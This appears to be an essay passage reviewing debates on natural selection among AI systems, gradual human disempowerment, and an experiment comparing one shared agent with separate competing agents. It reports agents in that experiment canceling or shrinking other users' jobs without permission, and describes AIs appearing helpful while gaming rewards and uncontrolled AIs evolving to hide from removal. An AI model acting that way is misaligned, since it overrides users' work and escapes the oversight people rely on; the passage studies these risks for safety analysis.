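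Hendrycks emphasizes the first part, but engineers can use the second to counteract it. Suppose half of all AI systems cut corners, and these systems make 20% more copies than the rest. After one generation, their share rises to about 55%. If developers also fix a tenth of the corner-cutters every generation, the share eventually settles at 40%. To eliminate corner-cutting, they would have to fix at least a sixth of the corner-cutters every generation.

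The result therefore depends on how well developers can recognize the problem. Hendrycks tells a 1908 story about a Paris dog that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog kept rescuing children for steaks until people discovered that it was pushing them in. An AI that only appears helpful can succeed in the same way. Hendrycks also points out that developers moved from programs with explicit rules to neural networks because the networks performed better, even though they were harder to inspect.

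In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI meets the minimum conditions for natural selection, but they compare its development to animal breeding. Breeders can select for obedience, and even a fiercely competitive market can reward obedience. AIs would become dangerous in the way Hendrycks fears if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry consider this comparison too reassuring. As Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue that a farmer who breeds cows for milk does not make them better at escaping, but a company that breeds AI for intelligence might. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. That is a weak comparison, because a chess program can only choose moves, while companies want AI agents that can write software, spend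 money and supervise other agents.

His reply about who does the selecting is stronger. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, but thousands of users with different tastes are still breeders, as medieval farmers were. Some may breed AI for fraud or addiction, and the harm would come from what those people wanted. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose coding agents rewrite themselves, keeps agents mainly by their scores on tests that people chose.

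Boudry expects AI to go feral at some point, by accident or on purpose. Imperfect attempts to remove it would favor the versions best at hiding, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. But he expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and security software, with obedient AIs helping people. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer with the precautionary principle: when the damage could be irreversible, uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection. This principle does not show that the danger is close, but even Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating AI agents. A ban needs a clear definition of what it covers, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose measurable tests for when a system's ability to evolve calls for special controls.

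### Losing influence without a takeover

Hendrycks doubts that AIs would cooperate with people out of self-interest for long, since cooperation benefits both sides only while each has something to offer. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to human institutions, arguing that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI seeks power. Votes, strikes and boycotts help keep institutions responsive, but institutions also serve people because they need people.

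Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and wages have historically made up about 60%. Businesses sell coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work, more of the economy's income will go to whoever owns or controls the AI, and businesses will make what those buyers want.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate them, and one that depends on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to the governments of oil-rich countries, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, though it already had strong institutions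 and still taxes its workers.

Culture has depended on people too. A belief that destroys everyone who holds it usually disappears with them, which has limited how harmful beliefs can become. AI could keep such a belief going without human believers. In a small early example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a hostile, emotional personality called Sydney. Accounts by users and journalists became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of instructions could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

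All of this can happen without an intelligence explosion. An employer replaces a worker when AI does the job better or more cheaply, whether AI took three years or thirty to reach that point. Employers who refuse lose business to competitors who switch to AI. Slower progress would give people more time to respond, but employers would still have an incentive to replace workers.

Trying to fix one institution can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they then depend on a government that no longer relies on them.

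People might lose influence while getting richer. Suppose their income grows by 2% a year and the whole economy grows by 10%. After 50 years they are 2.7 times as rich, but their share of total income has fallen to about 2% of what it was. This matters most for scarce goods, as Pueyo argued. If the price of land rises as fast as the economy grows, people can afford only about 2% as much land as before.

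### Would ownership and law protect people?

The most common objection is that people will still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money would still decide which culture and products succeed. This could leave a few people with enormous power, but it is hard to see why they would all give it up.

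*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replies with the example of the Industrial Revolution, when factory owners overtook landowners who had started out much richer. Suppose a landowner has 100 times as much wealth as a factory owner but earns 3% a year, while the factory owner earns 20%. If both reinvest everything, the factory owner is richer after about 30 years. People who own houses and ordinary shares today could fall behind the owners of AI in the same way. They could try to buy shares in everything, but ordinary investors often cannot buy into private companies when those companies are growing fastest.

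Yet the landowners lost influence to other people, so the example is better evidence that most people could lose influence to a few owners than that everyone could lose it to machines. Machines might still gain control without legally owning anything. An owner who cannot understand a company's decisions has to trust the AI that manages it, much as small shareholders trust executives today. How safe that is depends on whether the AI is honest and shares the owner's goals.

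Much of the disagreement depends on this condition. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that if engineers make AI reliably loyal, humans are about ten times less likely to lose all power than to face either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by disloyal AI. In its scenario, a few dozen people would control the leading companies and governments, and truthful AI advisers would warn them in time to cooperate.

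An agreement should be easier to reach with so few people involved, but a warning may not be enough, since the heads of the leading AI companies have already called their race dangerous without ending it. Having humans in charge would also be little comfort to anyone outside that small group.

Giving everyone a loyal AI assistant would help, but *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* notes that companies and states also pursue goals of their own. It supposes, for illustration, that individuals have 60% of the power to shape events, companies 20% and states 20%. If assistants doubled the power of individuals while larger AI systems quadrupled that of companies and states, individuals' share would fall to about 43%.

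Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show people sliding toward disaster without fighting back, when in fact they would organize, strike and elect politicians who promised to protect them. Expectations alone can change events, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological one.

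This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance works best while people still have something to withhold. A strike by workers whom AI can replace achieves little, and a protest is easier to suppress if machines do the policing. It therefore matters a great deal that people notice the problem early and act in time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major business decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

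### An experiment with competing agents

People already use AI agents that compete with other people's agents for the same things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests whether groups do better with a separate agent for each person or one agent for everyone.

The experiments used four simulated settings. In the first, researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers facing a deadline shared the machines that test code. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone else. In the fourth, groups of people ordered food or booked trips together. The separate agents could communicate with each other. The table gives the results in three of the settings for two of Anthropic's models.

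| Setting | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code testing (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, a single agent honored one user's specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as separate agents did.

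The separate agents often failed through inaction or poor communication rather than greed. In the research setting, the share of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol that did anything fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent that completed the purchase had almost always received the request but often had not read it yet. At the clinic, however, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other, because they could still share information through patients' notes.

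Some agents did act selfishly. The GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' research jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario, possibly because an agent was setting priorities.

The single agent resembles a singleton in a small way, since one decision-maker serves everyone. But the experiment only weakly supports having one. Clearer instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' score at the clinic from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's 84%. In the research setting, adding a leader who ranked jobs by value let groups of four and eight beat the single agent. Shared rules can work as well as a single decision-maker if everyone follows them. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may have no leader to enforce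 such rules, and the same is true of competing states.

A real economy also has prices, which the simulations lacked. If the researchers could have bid for the budget, their agents would have learned which jobs mattered most to other people, though richer researchers could have outbid poorer ones. The single agent had advantages that no government has. It received everyone's requests directly, served at most a few dozen people, and had no interests of its own.

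Above all, the experiment involved no selection, because an agent's performance didn't affect how many users it had. A closer test of Hendrycks's argument would let users switch agents after every round and measure whether agents that cancel other people's jobs become more common. If users could also agree on rules and punish agents that broke them, the test would show how much enforcement it takes to stop job-cancelling agents from spreading.
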